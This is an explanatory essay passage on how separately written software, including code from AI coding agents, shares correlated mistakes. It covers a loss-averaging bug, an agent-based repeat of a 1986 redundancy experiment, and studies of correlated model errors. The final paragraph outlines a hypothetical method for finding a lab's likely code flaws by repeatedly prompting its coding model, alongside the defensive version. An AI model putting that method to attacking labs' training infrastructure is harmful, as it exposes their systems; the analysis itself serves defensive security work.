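Developers share ideas as well as code, so separately written frameworks can contain the same mistake. In October 2024, Unsloth reported an error in how many training libraries handled a batch too large to process at once. The libraries split the batch into pieces, averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged those averages, which is correct only if every piece contains the same number of tokens. If one piece has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 90 with an average loss of 1, the true average is 1.1, but averaging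 the two averages gives 1.5. Hugging Face confirmed that its own training library was affected. Comparing two libraries that both made this mistake would not have revealed it, even if they shared no code.

### Code written by the same few AI models

Language models make it much cheaper for a lab to write its own framework, but labs that use similar models may end up with similar mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested this by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and had each write one version of the anti-missile program. Forty-eight versions passed the 200 screening tests.

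More than half of those, 27, made no mistakes in a million further tests. But the others tended to fail together. Two or more versions failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same tests. Using different programming languages didn't prevent this. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them, which is only about as wide as the line is long.

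A majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a factor of three, compared with a factor of 19 for the students' programs. Even the factor of three overstates the benefit, because much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor version that caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures each. The launch problem has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same published solutions, which would make their mistakes unusually similar. The same could happen with training frameworks, because much of the public code for training models is also available to every company that trains a coding model.

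*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used a wider range of problems. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and the researchers then simulated majority votes. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24 per cent. Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

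The choice of models mattered most. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, while weak models tended to fail on the same inputs. This is encouraging for labs that use the best models available, but most of the 12 models were small or already old, and contest problems are far simpler than a framework.

A 2025 study by Kim, Garg and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found less encouraging results when it compared more than 350 models' answers to test questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because answering questions isn't the same as writing code, but it would be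 risky to assume that better models will make more varied mistakes.

Shared habits could also weaken the protection a lab gets from keeping its code secret. An attacker who knows or guesses which model a lab uses could ask that model to write a checkpoint loader several hundred times, look for recurring flaws, and try them against the lab without seeing its code. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, and it would work only if the lab's own tests had missed the same flaws. The lab's engineers could use the same method first by generating several hundred loaders, fuzzing them all, and testing their own loader for every recurring mistake.
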